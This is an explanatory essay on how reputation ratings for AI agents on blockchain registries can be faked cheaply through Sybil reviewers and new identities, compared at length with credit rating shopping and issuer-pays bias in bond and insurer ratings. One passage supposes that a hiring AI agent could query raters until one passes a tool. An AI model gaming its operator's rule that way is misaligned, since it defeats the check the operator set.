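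Inconsistent scales are more a problem of error than of gaming. By design, the standard allows clients to record any number under any tag, so that developers can store many kinds of data. On Base, 764 entries exceeded 100, and 95.5% of those recorded revenue, with typical values around 1,600. Averaging a 99 for uptime with a 1,600 for revenue gives about 850, which doesn't measure anything. Restricting the average to one tag doesn't always solve this. The 19 Ethereum entries tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some clients rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

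The same agent's average score also differed between blockchains. Among 159 agents that declared registrations on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and had feedback on each, the correlation between the two averages was 0.05. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent. On Ethereum, 98.7% had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. The share was 99.3% on Base and, after rounding, 100% on BNB Smart Chain. Honest clients may not have bothered to attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent any agent a payment of the type that x402 uses. Some of the other 93.8% may have paid another way or used a free service, but this is unlikely to explain most of them.

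Ratings that cited a proof of payment weren't more credible either, because the registry never checks the proof. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of these ratings as probably coordinated, the same share as for ratings without any evidence.

### How many top ratings it takes

The registry accepts any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rating can move a plain average to almost any value. A reviewer can move an average m over n ratings to a target t by submitting (n + 1)t − nm. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

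A scoring service can close this loophole by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. A manipulator then has to submit several top ratings. After k ratings at the maximum value max, the average is (nm + k × max)/(n + k). Requiring this to be at least t and solving for k gives

k = n(t − m)/(max − t), rounded up.

An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, because 2 × (90 − 85)/(100 − 90) = 1. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten ratings of 100, because 10 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 10. The number needed grows with the number of existing ratings, so a long honest record makes manipulation harder but never impossible.

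Most agents don't have a long record. In a separate count of about 34,000 agents, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, found that about 95% had no client feedback and only 35 had feedback from more than four clients. Among rated agents whose scores seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

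Each rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needed one rating to pass a threshold of 90, so these are also the median costs of pushing an agent over that threshold. At the median fee, all 122,798 pieces of feedback on Base would have cost about $330.

The candidate for the $15,000 contract review had a 75% success rate over the 40 reviews from accounts that had also reviewed other agents. To reach the operator's 95% threshold, it would need 40 × 20/5 = 160 fake successes, which would cost about $8.80 on Ethereum.

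Raising the threshold forces the manipulator to buy more ratings, because it narrows the gap between the threshold and the maximum score. The agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs 10 fakes to reach 90, 30 to reach 95 and 190 to reach 99. But 190 fakes cost about 51 cents on Base, and a threshold of 99 would also exclude honest agents with one mediocre review.

Rivals can use the same method to lower a score, which takes fewer ratings when the score is near the top of the scale. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 95, a single zero lowers the average to 86.4, and the agent needs four ratings of 100 to get back to 90.

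Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of manipulation with the money at stake. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90. The comparison understates some agents' income because it leaves out payments into shared wallets. It is also a poor measure of the profit from manipulation, because past income is not the extra income that a better score would bring. The sums are tiny, so a serious thief has little to steal so far. The ratio would matter more if agents started hiring one another for $15,000 jobs while inflating a rating still cost a fraction of a cent.

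### Sybil reviewers

An owner can get around the registry's ban on self-review by opening a new account and sending it enough money to pay the transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues used these transfers to look for Sybil identities. For each reviewer, they found the account that had first sent it money, then the account that had first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if their money went back to the same source.

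| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged feedback on the scores of agents that kept some | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

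Once the researchers removed the flagged feedback, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no score. A service can't correct these agents' ratings by discounting the fake feedback, because no score would remain, and can only report the ratings as unknown.

On Ethereum, however, the flagged reviews raised scores (last row of the table). The effect was largest among agents with a valid description file and a live service, for which a good score would be most useful. Of these agents, 81% had flagged feedback, which raised the median score by 15.9 points. One group of nine linked accounts wrote 90 reviews of just three agents and gave a score of 100 in 89% of them, which fits the definition of gaming well.

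On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reviews lowered scores. One group of 20 linked accounts wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain, and most of them gave a score of 70. It is unclear what a seller would gain from thousands of 70s. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts then did nothing more. Xiong and colleagues think these patterns look more like automated mass rating than independent reviews. Some of it may be testing, or an attempt to make a new platform look busy. The share of Sybil reviewers therefore doesn't show how many reviewers were trying to manipulate a score, but an agent that relied on the averages would be misled either way.

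The test for coordination can also flag honest reviewers, since two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could have the same original funder. The paper doesn't estimate how often the test makes this mistake. The test can also miss a cheat who funds each account from a different source. The case studies are more convincing than the percentages because they show behaviour, such as 80 accounts following the same routine, as well as shared funding.

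These results are also limited to operators and scoring services that ignore the standard's warning against unfiltered averages. The contract now makes callers name the reviewers whose feedback they want to average. The warning is hard to follow, however, because somebody has to decide which reviewers are honest, and Xiong and colleagues do not yet consider any service adequate for rating reviewers, as the designers had expected such services to do. Filtering also reduces privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, points out that filtering depends on identifying reviewers, while the registry lets anyone list every review that a given client has left for an agent.

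The earlier text of the Ethereum standard was stricter. It limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required clients to have the agent's signed permission to leave feedback. These rules would have prevented the single extreme rating and made it harder for a rival to post uninvited complaints. They would not have stopped an agent from signing permissions for its own fake clients, and according to the text itself, signed permission only partly reduces spam. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, is instead designed to limit how much trust a group of fake accounts can obtain from honest ones.

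Xiong and colleagues found that the ratings were cheap to fake and that coordinated reviewers wrote most of them. They didn't investigate whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated score, leaving that to future work. Their data also don't show whether any agent hired a bad candidate as a result, or how many agents consult the registry before they pay.

### Starting again under a new name

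A rated party can also abandon a bad record. An agent that has cheated its clients can register again under a new number, with no complaints attached. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this makes cheating worthwhile.

In their model, an agent gets more business if it has a better score or a better track record behind that score. In each period, it can either work honestly, earning a fee and spending something on quality, or steal part of the money clients have entrusted to it, then pay to re-enter the market with a poor reputation. A good reputation therefore gives the agent more future income to lose if it steals, but also gives it access to more client money.

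Their baseline figures show how the two effects compete. The agent can steal 70% of the business it handles or earn a 6% fee on it. Suppose an agent can attract at most $1,000 of business per period. Re-entry then costs $50, and a new identity attracts $10 of business. Suppose also that the agent values income one period later at 90% of income now, and that reputations change so slowly that they are practically fixed. Gatta and colleagues solve this limiting case exactly.

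An agent that handles $400 per period earns $24 in fees each period, which is worth $240 in total after discounting. Stealing would bring in $280, minus the $50 re-entry cost, plus about $5 for the value of its future under the new name, or about $235, so the agent stays honest. An agent that handles $500 would get $300 from honesty and about $305 from theft, so it steals. Theft becomes the better option above about $446 per period. Beyond that point, the agents with the best reputations gain the most from cheating, and a gate that admits only highly rated candidates sends them business.

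This reverses if the agent is more patient. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.90, each dollar of business handled honestly earns fees worth $1.20 over time, while stealing it once yields 70 cents. Honesty is then more profitable at every level of reputation, and its advantage grows with reputation. In the limiting case, if the agent has no deposit to forfeit, a higher reputation favors theft when the stealable share is larger than the fee divided by one minus the discount factor, and honesty when it is smaller.

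The cost of re-entry matters just as much. In the example with the 90% discount, an agent that could re-enter for free would steal at any level of reputation, while a $106 re-entry cost would deter even an agent handling the full $1,000.

A forced restart nevertheless deters cheating better than letting the agent keep its identity. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future business, theft is at least as attractive when more of the agent's reputation survives it. In their numerical solutions, a forced restart generally left fewer situations in which theft paid. Without one, an agent with a long good record can steal several times before it needs a new identity. The candidate for the contract review has 330 successes out of 340, so after one theft that the client reports as a failure, its success rate is still 96.8%. It would pass a 95% threshold until eight clients had reported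 thefts.

The model is purely theoretical, and its figures are illustrative. It also assumes that feedback is honest, so a new identity has to earn its reputation. In the ERC-8004 registries, an agent that starts again could buy 300 fake reviews on Base for about 81 cents, or buy an established agent's token and inherit its feedback. Either way, it would skip most of the slow rebuilding that is meant to deter cheating.

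An operator who can't tell a newcomer from a cheat returning under a new identity may refuse any agent without a record. This protects the operator but shuts out honest newcomers, who make up much of a market in which most agents have no reviews. Such a newcomer can't get a first client without a record, or a record without a first client, but could get around this with a handful of fake reviews that cost a few cents.

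## How rated parties choose a lenient rater

A tool maker stuck at a score of 69 can also look for another rater instead of changing the tool or its reviews. If several raters cover the tool, the maker can collect a score from each and show customers only the best one. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates ratings even when every rater is honest. The evidence for it comes from finance, and the most current case is American life insurance. The implications for AI agents are inferences from that case and from arithmetic.

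### How honest raters produce inflated ratings

Suppose a rating equals the true grade plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one notch. A borrower asks two such raters and publishes the higher rating. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Over many borrowers, the errors in that average cancel out, so the published rating is too high by half the average gap. If the errors are normally distributed, the gap averages 2/√π, or 1.13 notches, so the published rating is about 0.56 notches too high. The last column of the table shows the effect on a bond whose true grade is one notch too low to pass a threshold.

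| Raters asked | Average overstatement of the best rating | Chance that the bond passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 notches | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 notches | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 notches | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 notches | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 notches | 82% |

Shopping for ratings works only because raters disagree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the better of two ratings is on average only 0.28 notches too high, and if they always make the same mistake, a second rating doesn't help the borrower. Having a variety of raters makes relying parties less likely to all fail together, but it also gives each rated party more ratings to choose from.

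Skreta and Veldkamp set out the theory of ratings shopping in 2009. In their model the raters are unbiased, and shopping becomes worthwhile when assets are so complicated that honest raters differ. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) cites them for one of the usual explanations of why the mortgage ratings failed, but examines whether the information available at the time could have supported such high grades even without bad incentives.

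The theory also depends on relying parties taking the published rating at face value. If they knew that every borrower had asked two raters, they could subtract 0.56 notches, and their estimate would have a typical error of 0.83 notches, compared with 1 for a single rating. But they seldom know how many raters a borrower asked. If half of borrowers ask one rater and half ask three, the right correction on average is 0.42 notches. After that correction, borrowers who asked three raters are still rated 0.42 notches too high, and borrowers who asked only one are rated 0.42 too low and so have a reason to start shopping around.

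Rated parties don't always seek a second rating to find a more lenient rater. A.M. Best, an agency that specialises in insurers, once had little competition. When S&P entered that market, the insurers that sought a second rating were of above-average quality for their A.M. Best grade, according to Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2011), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*. A good insurer in a broad grade gains from a rater that can distinguish it from the weaker ones.

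### What a better rating is worth to a life insurer

American federal agencies have removed ratings from many of their rules since 2008, but the states regulate insurers, and their capital rules still depend on ratings. Under these rules, which the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates, an insurer needs capital equal to a percentage of each bond's value, and the bond's rating determines the percentage. An insurer needs about $1.5 million for a $100 million bond rated BBB, and about $3.15 million if the bond is rated BB-plus, two notches lower.

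The rating does not have to be public. An agency discloses a private letter rating only to the borrower or to a small group of investors, but the rules give it the same weight as a public rating. If a bond has an eligible rating of either kind, credit analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office do not analyze it, and a fixed table turns the rating into a capital charge. The regulator is the relying party here, and its reliance is close to mechanical. The insurer that owns the bond gains from a high grade, much as a borrower would.

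Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. Most private ratings come from three smaller agencies, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones. Specialised firms rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from 2,000 four years earlier, while the three biggest agencies stayed at about 1,000, according to an International Monetary Fund count cited by Institutional Investor.

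Insurers and fund managers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. A change in the capital rules offers a way to test this. Until 2021 the rules had six broad grades, so a bond rated AAA and one rated A-minus both needed capital of 0.39%. The reform created 20 grades, with 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A-minus. A better rating had lowered the capital requirement only if it moved a bond into another broad grade, but after the reform nearly every notch lowered it. The smaller steps soften cliff effects but give rated parties more reason to shop for a lenient rater.

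The reform raised some insurers' capital requirements much more than others', depending on the bonds they already held. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that insurers more exposed to the reform increased their use of private ratings more, which suggests that confidentiality was not the only motive. An insurer whose exposure was one standard deviation higher raised the privately rated share of its bonds by 0.77 percentage points more, a large difference given that the average share before the reform was 1.57%. The effect was strongest among insurers with little spare capital.

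### The withdrawn study of 109 securities

In 2024 NAIC analysts compared private ratings with the Securities Valuation Office's grades for 109 securities. The private rating was higher for about 97% of them, by an average of 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The analysts warned that taking private ratings at face value could leave insurers with too little capital. Gschossmann and colleagues report that the gap was wider for ratings from smaller agencies.

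The industry objected, and in May 2025 the NAIC took the report off its website for "further editorial work", saying readers could misconstrue the information (NAIC, 2025). It had published no new version by June 2026.

The 109 securities are a poor sample for judging whether private raters are lenient, because insurers chose which bonds to have rated again. Suppose the NAIC's office and the private rater are both honest, each with a one-notch error, and an insurer switches to the private rating only if it gains at least two notches. Only about 8% of bonds would offer such a gain, but those bonds would make up the study's sample, with an average gain of about 2.6 notches. Among them, the private rating would on average be 1.3 notches too high and the office's grade 1.3 notches too low. So the study is good evidence of shopping but weak evidence that the private raters have low standards.

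### Losses on privately rated bonds

A better test is what happened to the bonds later, which Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School examined in *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a working paper posted in June 2026. They used insurers' annual filings, which list each bond and show whether its rating is private, to compare privately and publicly rated bonds with the same regulatory grade. They measured losses by impairments, which an insurer records when it no longer expects to recover what it paid.

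*Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Royal Gazette, describes a study in which privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer an impairment as publicly rated ones, though the rate was still below 1%. A private BBB was about as likely to lose money as a public BB-plus or BB, which are two to three notches lower. Privately rated bonds were also downgraded less often. Bonds that moved from the NAIC's in-house grading to a private rating were upgraded more than four times as often as they were downgraded. The researchers estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' record.

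Shopping among honest raters probably wouldn't produce a difference that large by itself. Three agencies issue most of these ratings, and if the typical error is one notch, the highest of three honest ratings is on average 0.85 notches too high. For that average to reach 2.5 notches, the typical error would have to be about three notches, the distance from A-minus to BBB-minus. Either private ratings are very imprecise or some of the raters are lenient, perhaps because of who pays them.

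Within days, KBRA published a reply by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They object that an impairment is an accounting entry, not a default, and that the study weights a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million. They also point out that the researchers inferred the gap in notches from a small number of impairments, then applied a two-notch downgrade to every privately rated bond. The strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of the privately rated total. Even if the estimate is right, they say, the extra capital is roughly 0.5% of what the industry has.

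KBRA sells private ratings, but several of its points are sound. The study's weakest step is its extrapolation to all private ratings, which directly affects the $4.5 billion figure. The complaint about accounting entries is less serious, because the study used the same measure for public bonds. It would matter if insurers recorded impairments more readily on private bonds, but the opposite seems at least as likely, since brokers or the insurers themselves often value those bonds.

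Morningstar DBRS called the study "severely flawed" and complained that it treats all rating firms alike. The data did not include which firm rated each bond, so it is unclear from the study whether one lenient agency accounts for most of the gap. Both firms told Bloomberg that they apply the same standards to private and public ratings. Egan-Jones declined to comment.

Gschossmann and colleagues tried to remove differences between borrowers by comparing bonds from the same issuer in the same year. After they allowed for features such as collateral and maturity, the capital charge on the privately rated bond was about 1.9 percentage points lower. A BBB bond's entire charge is about 1.5%, so much of the gap must come from lower-rated issuers. This fits KBRA's reading that the problem is concentrated in junk bonds.

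### Default risk and bonds that are hard to sell

*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study, points to the safer bonds instead. It first compares spreads, the extra yield that investors get over a Treasury bond of similar maturity. Among bonds that life insurers bought from 2020 to 2025, those with private ratings had spreads 126 basis points (1.26 percentage points) higher than comparable publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The spreads on public A-minus and BBB-minus bonds differ by about 120 basis points, so buyers were treating private ratings as roughly three notches too high.

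A high spread can compensate investors for the risk of default or for the difficulty of selling the bond. Ratings measure only default risk, so Drexler and Polacek estimated the two separately. They counted a bond as in default if an insurer reported it in the lowest regulatory grade. Privately rated bonds defaulted 0.5 percentage points more often than comparable public ones. This difference is equivalent to about one notch and is only weakly statistically significant. It was 1.3 points, or about three notches, in the safer half of the sample (rated BBB-plus or better), and there was no difference in the riskier half.

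The difficulty of selling was estimated from how far prices fell when insurers sold. If insurers sold everything they held of an issue, the spread on a privately rated bond would rise by about 47 basis points more than on a publicly rated one. One notch of extra default risk around BBB adds about 57 basis points. Together these explain 104 of the 126 basis points. On these estimates, nearly half of the explained gap reflects illiquidity and does not mean that the rating was wrong about default. Drexler and Polacek add that the secrecy of the ratings may itself make the bonds harder to sell.

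The two research teams therefore disagree about where the inflation is. The Columbia results are strongest for junk bonds, while the Chicago results show no inflation there. How each study measures trouble may explain part of the disagreement. A privately rated bond's regulatory grade normally comes from the private rating, so a rater that is slow to downgrade would also keep some failing bonds out of the Chicago count of defaults, which would hide inflation. This cannot explain the large gap among investment-grade bonds, although that gap rests on only 34 defaults of privately rated bonds.

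Drexler and Polacek also found that a private rating no longer helped to predict default once they took the spread into account. The ratings had not misled buyers, who demanded a higher yield. But the capital rules don't depend on the yield, so the ratings still lowered the capital buyers needed.

### Whether the inflation endangers insurers

An inflated rating need not put an insurer at risk of failure. Powell and Morris (2026), in *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, estimated each life insurer's probability of insolvency from past failures and financial indicators, then compared it with the insurer's holdings of private debt. An insurer with 10 percentage points more of its assets in private debt had an estimated probability of insolvency about 0.13 points lower. Within individual insurers over time, the relationship was still negative but no longer statistically significant. They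 suggest that stronger insurers may be better able to choose and manage private debt.

These results are evidence against the fear that private credit is already weakening insurers. But the paper does not test whether the ratings are accurate, and an insurer's balance sheet can be accurate in every other respect while its bonds carry inflated grades. The years studied were also fairly calm, and private credit was only about 6% of the industry's assets in 2025 by the paper's definition. The paper's publisher, the International Center for Law & Economics, is a think tank that says its funders include firms with interests on both sides.

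Regulators have meanwhile tightened the rules. Insurers must now submit a report from the agency explaining each private rating, although NAIC (2025) acknowledged that a very large number of ratings lacked one at a recent year-end. In 2024 the NAIC gave its Securities Valuation Office the power to challenge ratings from January 2026, but KBRA notes that the start was delayed. In September 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported new checks on ratings and valuation.

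According to J.P. Morgan, the office can seek to remove a rating only if it differs from the office's own opinion by three notches or more. So an insurer that finds a rater two notches more generous than the office can keep the benefit of the higher rating.

### Gates that accept any one of several raters

An operator may reasonably accept ratings from several raters, because no single service covers most agents and using only one would exclude many good candidates for lack of a score. The operator might therefore write the rule "hire if any approved rater gives 70 or more".

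If each rater's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, a tool with a true score of 66 is one standard deviation below the gate of 70, so the last column of the table above applies. One honest rater would pass it 16% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass it 82% of the time. Adding a rater to such a list can admit more candidates but never exclude one. If a single rater on the list scores everyone ten points too high, the gate is in effect 60 for any tool maker that knows which rater to use.

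Often the maker would know which service would score it higher. The candidate for the $15,000 contract review scored 97% with one service and 75% with another because the services counted different reviewers. That difference comes from their methods and will persist, so the candidate can cite the first service without trying several and hoping for an error in its favor.

A rated party can shop even with a single rater if it can request new tests whenever it likes and show only the best result. The tool with a true score of 66 would need about six attempts on average to pass the gate of 70. A borrower has to pay an agency to analyse a bond, while an automated rater may be able to retest a tool in minutes, so a tool maker could make many more attempts than a borrower.

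Whether an operator can correct for rating shopping depends on who fetches the ratings. If the hiring agent queries every approved rater itself, it sees the low scores as well as the high one and could average them, whereas an "any rater" rule ignores the low scores. If the candidate presents a signed rating of its choice, the hiring agent cannot tell how many raters refused to pass it, and the operator needs that number to correct for shopping. This second case is closer to private letter ratings. Requiring several raters to agree introduces the opposite bias, since the lower of two honest ratings is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low.

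The hiring agent might also shop for ratings itself. Like an insurer under the capital rules, it has a goal, finishing its task, and a rule that stands in the way. If the first approved service rated a tool 66, the agent could query others until one returned the required 70, and it would still have obeyed its operator's rule. The insurers' response to the 2021 reform makes this a reasonable worry, but it is not evidence that agents behave this way.

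*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) discusses a system in which private firms would regulate AI companies, and takes the credit rating agencies as a warning. Without strong oversight, it says, such firms "may only 'compete' by lowering their standards". A gate that accepts any approved rater invites this competition, because a rater that passes more candidates attracts more of them and the operator's rule never penalises the rater for being wrong.

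## Who pays the rater, and what that does to ratings

A rater paid by the parties it rates has a reason to be lenient, because a customer who gets a low score can go elsewhere. Credit rating agencies work this way under an arrangement called issuer-pays, in which the borrower chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Other ways of funding ratings remove this incentive but cause other problems, including a shortage of ratings.

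An issuer-paid rater also has to protect its reputation, because customers will pay for a high score only while relying parties believe it. Suppose a rater's future business is worth $10 million, and inflating one customer's score carries a 5% chance that relying parties find out and drop the rater. The expected loss is $500,000, so the rater won't inflate the score to win a $300,000 contract. If a competitor then cuts the value of the rater's future business to $4 million, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and inflating the score becomes profitable.

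The figures are invented, but they illustrate the effect of mechanical reliance. An agent whose gate names one rater keeps using it after the rater's mistakes become public, until the operator rewrites the rule. The rater is therefore less likely to lose business over an inflated score.

### Five ways to pay for a rating

| Who pays | What the payer wants | Bias this invites | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
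| Rated party | A high rating | Too lenient | The rated party can choose the rater |
| Relying party | Usually accuracy | Too lenient if a rule rewards holding highly rated assets | Others can copy the rating without paying |
| Government or pooled fund | Whatever those who control the fund want | Depends on who controls the fund | The rater may lose little by being slow or wrong |
| Insurer | A good estimate of the claims it will pay | Neglect of harm that the policy does not cover | The insurer must be able to measure the risk |
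| Advertisers, or buyers of the rater's other services | Attention, or a product | Alarming scores if the rater sells protection, kind ones for its customers | Relying parties may not see the commercial link |

Charging the relying party might reduce leniency, but it is hard to sustain. If 900 of the 1,000 agents that could share a $2,000 test copy the result without paying, the other 100 have to pay $20 each, as much as a quick check of their own would cost. Some of them then drop out, the price rises again, and the rater may never run the test. Cole and Cooley (2023, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*) modelled both arrangements and found that charging investors is efficient if raters can overcome this free-rider problem, but leads to under-provision if they can't.

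### Why credit rating agencies began charging borrowers

Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. One likely reason is that cheap photocopying made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the observation that the change coincided with the spread of photocopying.

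The new fees also paid for more analysis. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021) cites a 1974 report finding that Moody's employed no more than four people at any time between 1920 and 1935. The report attributed the agencies' later hiring of many professional analysts partly to the issuer-pays model. Smith and Wright also found that Securities and Exchange Commission officials argued over whether to endorse ratings that issuers had paid for, and that some staff preferred to rely on market prices. The commission still wrote the ratings into its 1975 capital rule for brokers.

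Software makes copying even easier, because an agent can send a score to thousands of others in one message. But copies of a score that changes daily go out of date sooner than copies of a printed manual, so a rater of AI agents might be able to charge relying parties where a rater of 30-year bonds could not.

### Charging for the same bonds, before and after 1974

For about four years before July 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

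If borrowers had simply become safer, both agencies' ratings would have risen, so comparing their ratings of the same bond rules out that explanation. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which lowered a typical issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if the fees caused the increase.

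*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation for the same increase. An issuer with a contract has more reason to share confidential information with the agency, and reassuring information could justify a higher rating. In this study, the more optimistic ratings of issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After the switch, these agencies also became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with investor-paid agencies.

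The two studies are compatible if issuer payment led to both some leniency and some real information. Given the 2014 study, it is hard to attribute the whole increase to inflation. But better information should sometimes lower a rating, and it is not obvious why it would raise ratings only where the agency or the issuer had most to gain. The increase was also small, so the episode is better evidence of the bias's direction than of how large it can get.

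### The entry of Fitch

Fitch was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until it expanded in the late 1990s, partly by buying competitors. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used those differences to examine how Moody's and S&P responded to competition between 1995 and 2006.

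The two incumbents gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was higher. When Fitch's share was one standard deviation higher, about 14 percentage points, ratings were higher by the equivalent of one notch for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same firms over time and allowed for changes in their finances, the difference fell to one notch for about one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which benefit most from a high rating.

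The ratings also became less informative. S&P's speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as its investment-grade firms in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison comes from a single specification and the data contained fewer than 200 defaults.

Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did, so issuers were not simply abandoning the stricter agencies. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits the incumbents could expect from a good reputation, as in the example of the $4 million rater. This is plausible, but Moody's revenue grew from $457 million to $2.26 billion between 1997 and 2007, so it still had a lot of future business to protect.

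The result is also in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure, Fitch's market share, and found no relation with rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to address this problem, for example by predicting Fitch's later share from its 1995 share. The corporate bond evidence therefore only modestly supports the idea that more competition among issuer-paid raters inflates ratings.

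### Adjustments to the ratings of pooled debt

Evidence from CDOs, the pooled securities that failed in 2007 and 2008, shows much larger departures from a rater's own standards. An agency's model estimates how large a CDO's top slice can be and still deserve an AAA rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs to compare the size of the AAA slice that the model supported with the size that the agency approved.

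In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the agency's adjustments made the AAA slice larger, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The CDOs that looked worst in the model gained most. For the bottom fifth, the model supported an average AAA slice of 42.6%, but the agency approved 69.4%. In a $500 million CDO, that would raise the amount of AAA securities from $213 million to $347 million. The top fifth received almost no adjustment.

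The agency also applied a looser default standard than the one it published. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. Taking both departures into account, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

An agency can have good reasons to overrule its model, such as the managers' experience or protections like insurance, but Griffin and Tang found that these did not explain the adjustments, and that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The data contain no direct evidence of motive, but the bargaining position of the banks that assembled CDOs is suggestive. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they could often predict a rating before asking for it, and if they disagreed with one agency they could pay a small cancellation fee and try another.

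*Rating Shopping or Catering?* adds evidence of competitive pressure. It finds that when Moody's and S&P made different assumptions about the same CDO, the agency with the stricter assumptions adjusted its result upward. It also finds that AAA slices with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. If issuers had only been shopping among raters with fixed standards, the slices with two ratings should have been safer, because both agencies had approved them. The higher default rate suggests that the raters were changing their answers to suit the customer, which the paper calls catering.

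### Inflated ratings without new fees

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that the wish to win new business was not the only cause of inflated ratings, because S&P's mortgage ratings stayed inflated after that business disappeared. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 but almost none after the end of 2007, so S&P had practically no new subprime fees to win.

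By April 2008, insuring an index of subprime bonds originally rated BBB-minus cost 85% to 94% of their face value upfront, so investors expected to lose almost everything. Analysts at UBS predicted losses on 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of subprime indexes, but S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS predicted that 257 bonds would lose all their principal, while S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade. All 257 eventually lost their full principal.

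Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. He argues that S&P's skills declined because issuers paid for ratings and regulations relied on them, which let the company make money for decades without being good at credit analysis. Removing issuer fees would not restore those skills. He would instead make agencies earn part of their income by selling research to investors.

Lucas cites his own work for several of the UBS forecasts, but the market prices support them. A bigger problem is that S&P had other reasons to avoid downgrades. It still did other business with the same banks, and mass downgrades would have looked like an admission of error when lawsuits were likely. In 2015 it paid $1.5 billion to settle a government claim over its earlier ratings. The episode is good evidence that inflated ratings can outlast the fees that may have caused them, but weaker evidence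 that the fees did no harm.

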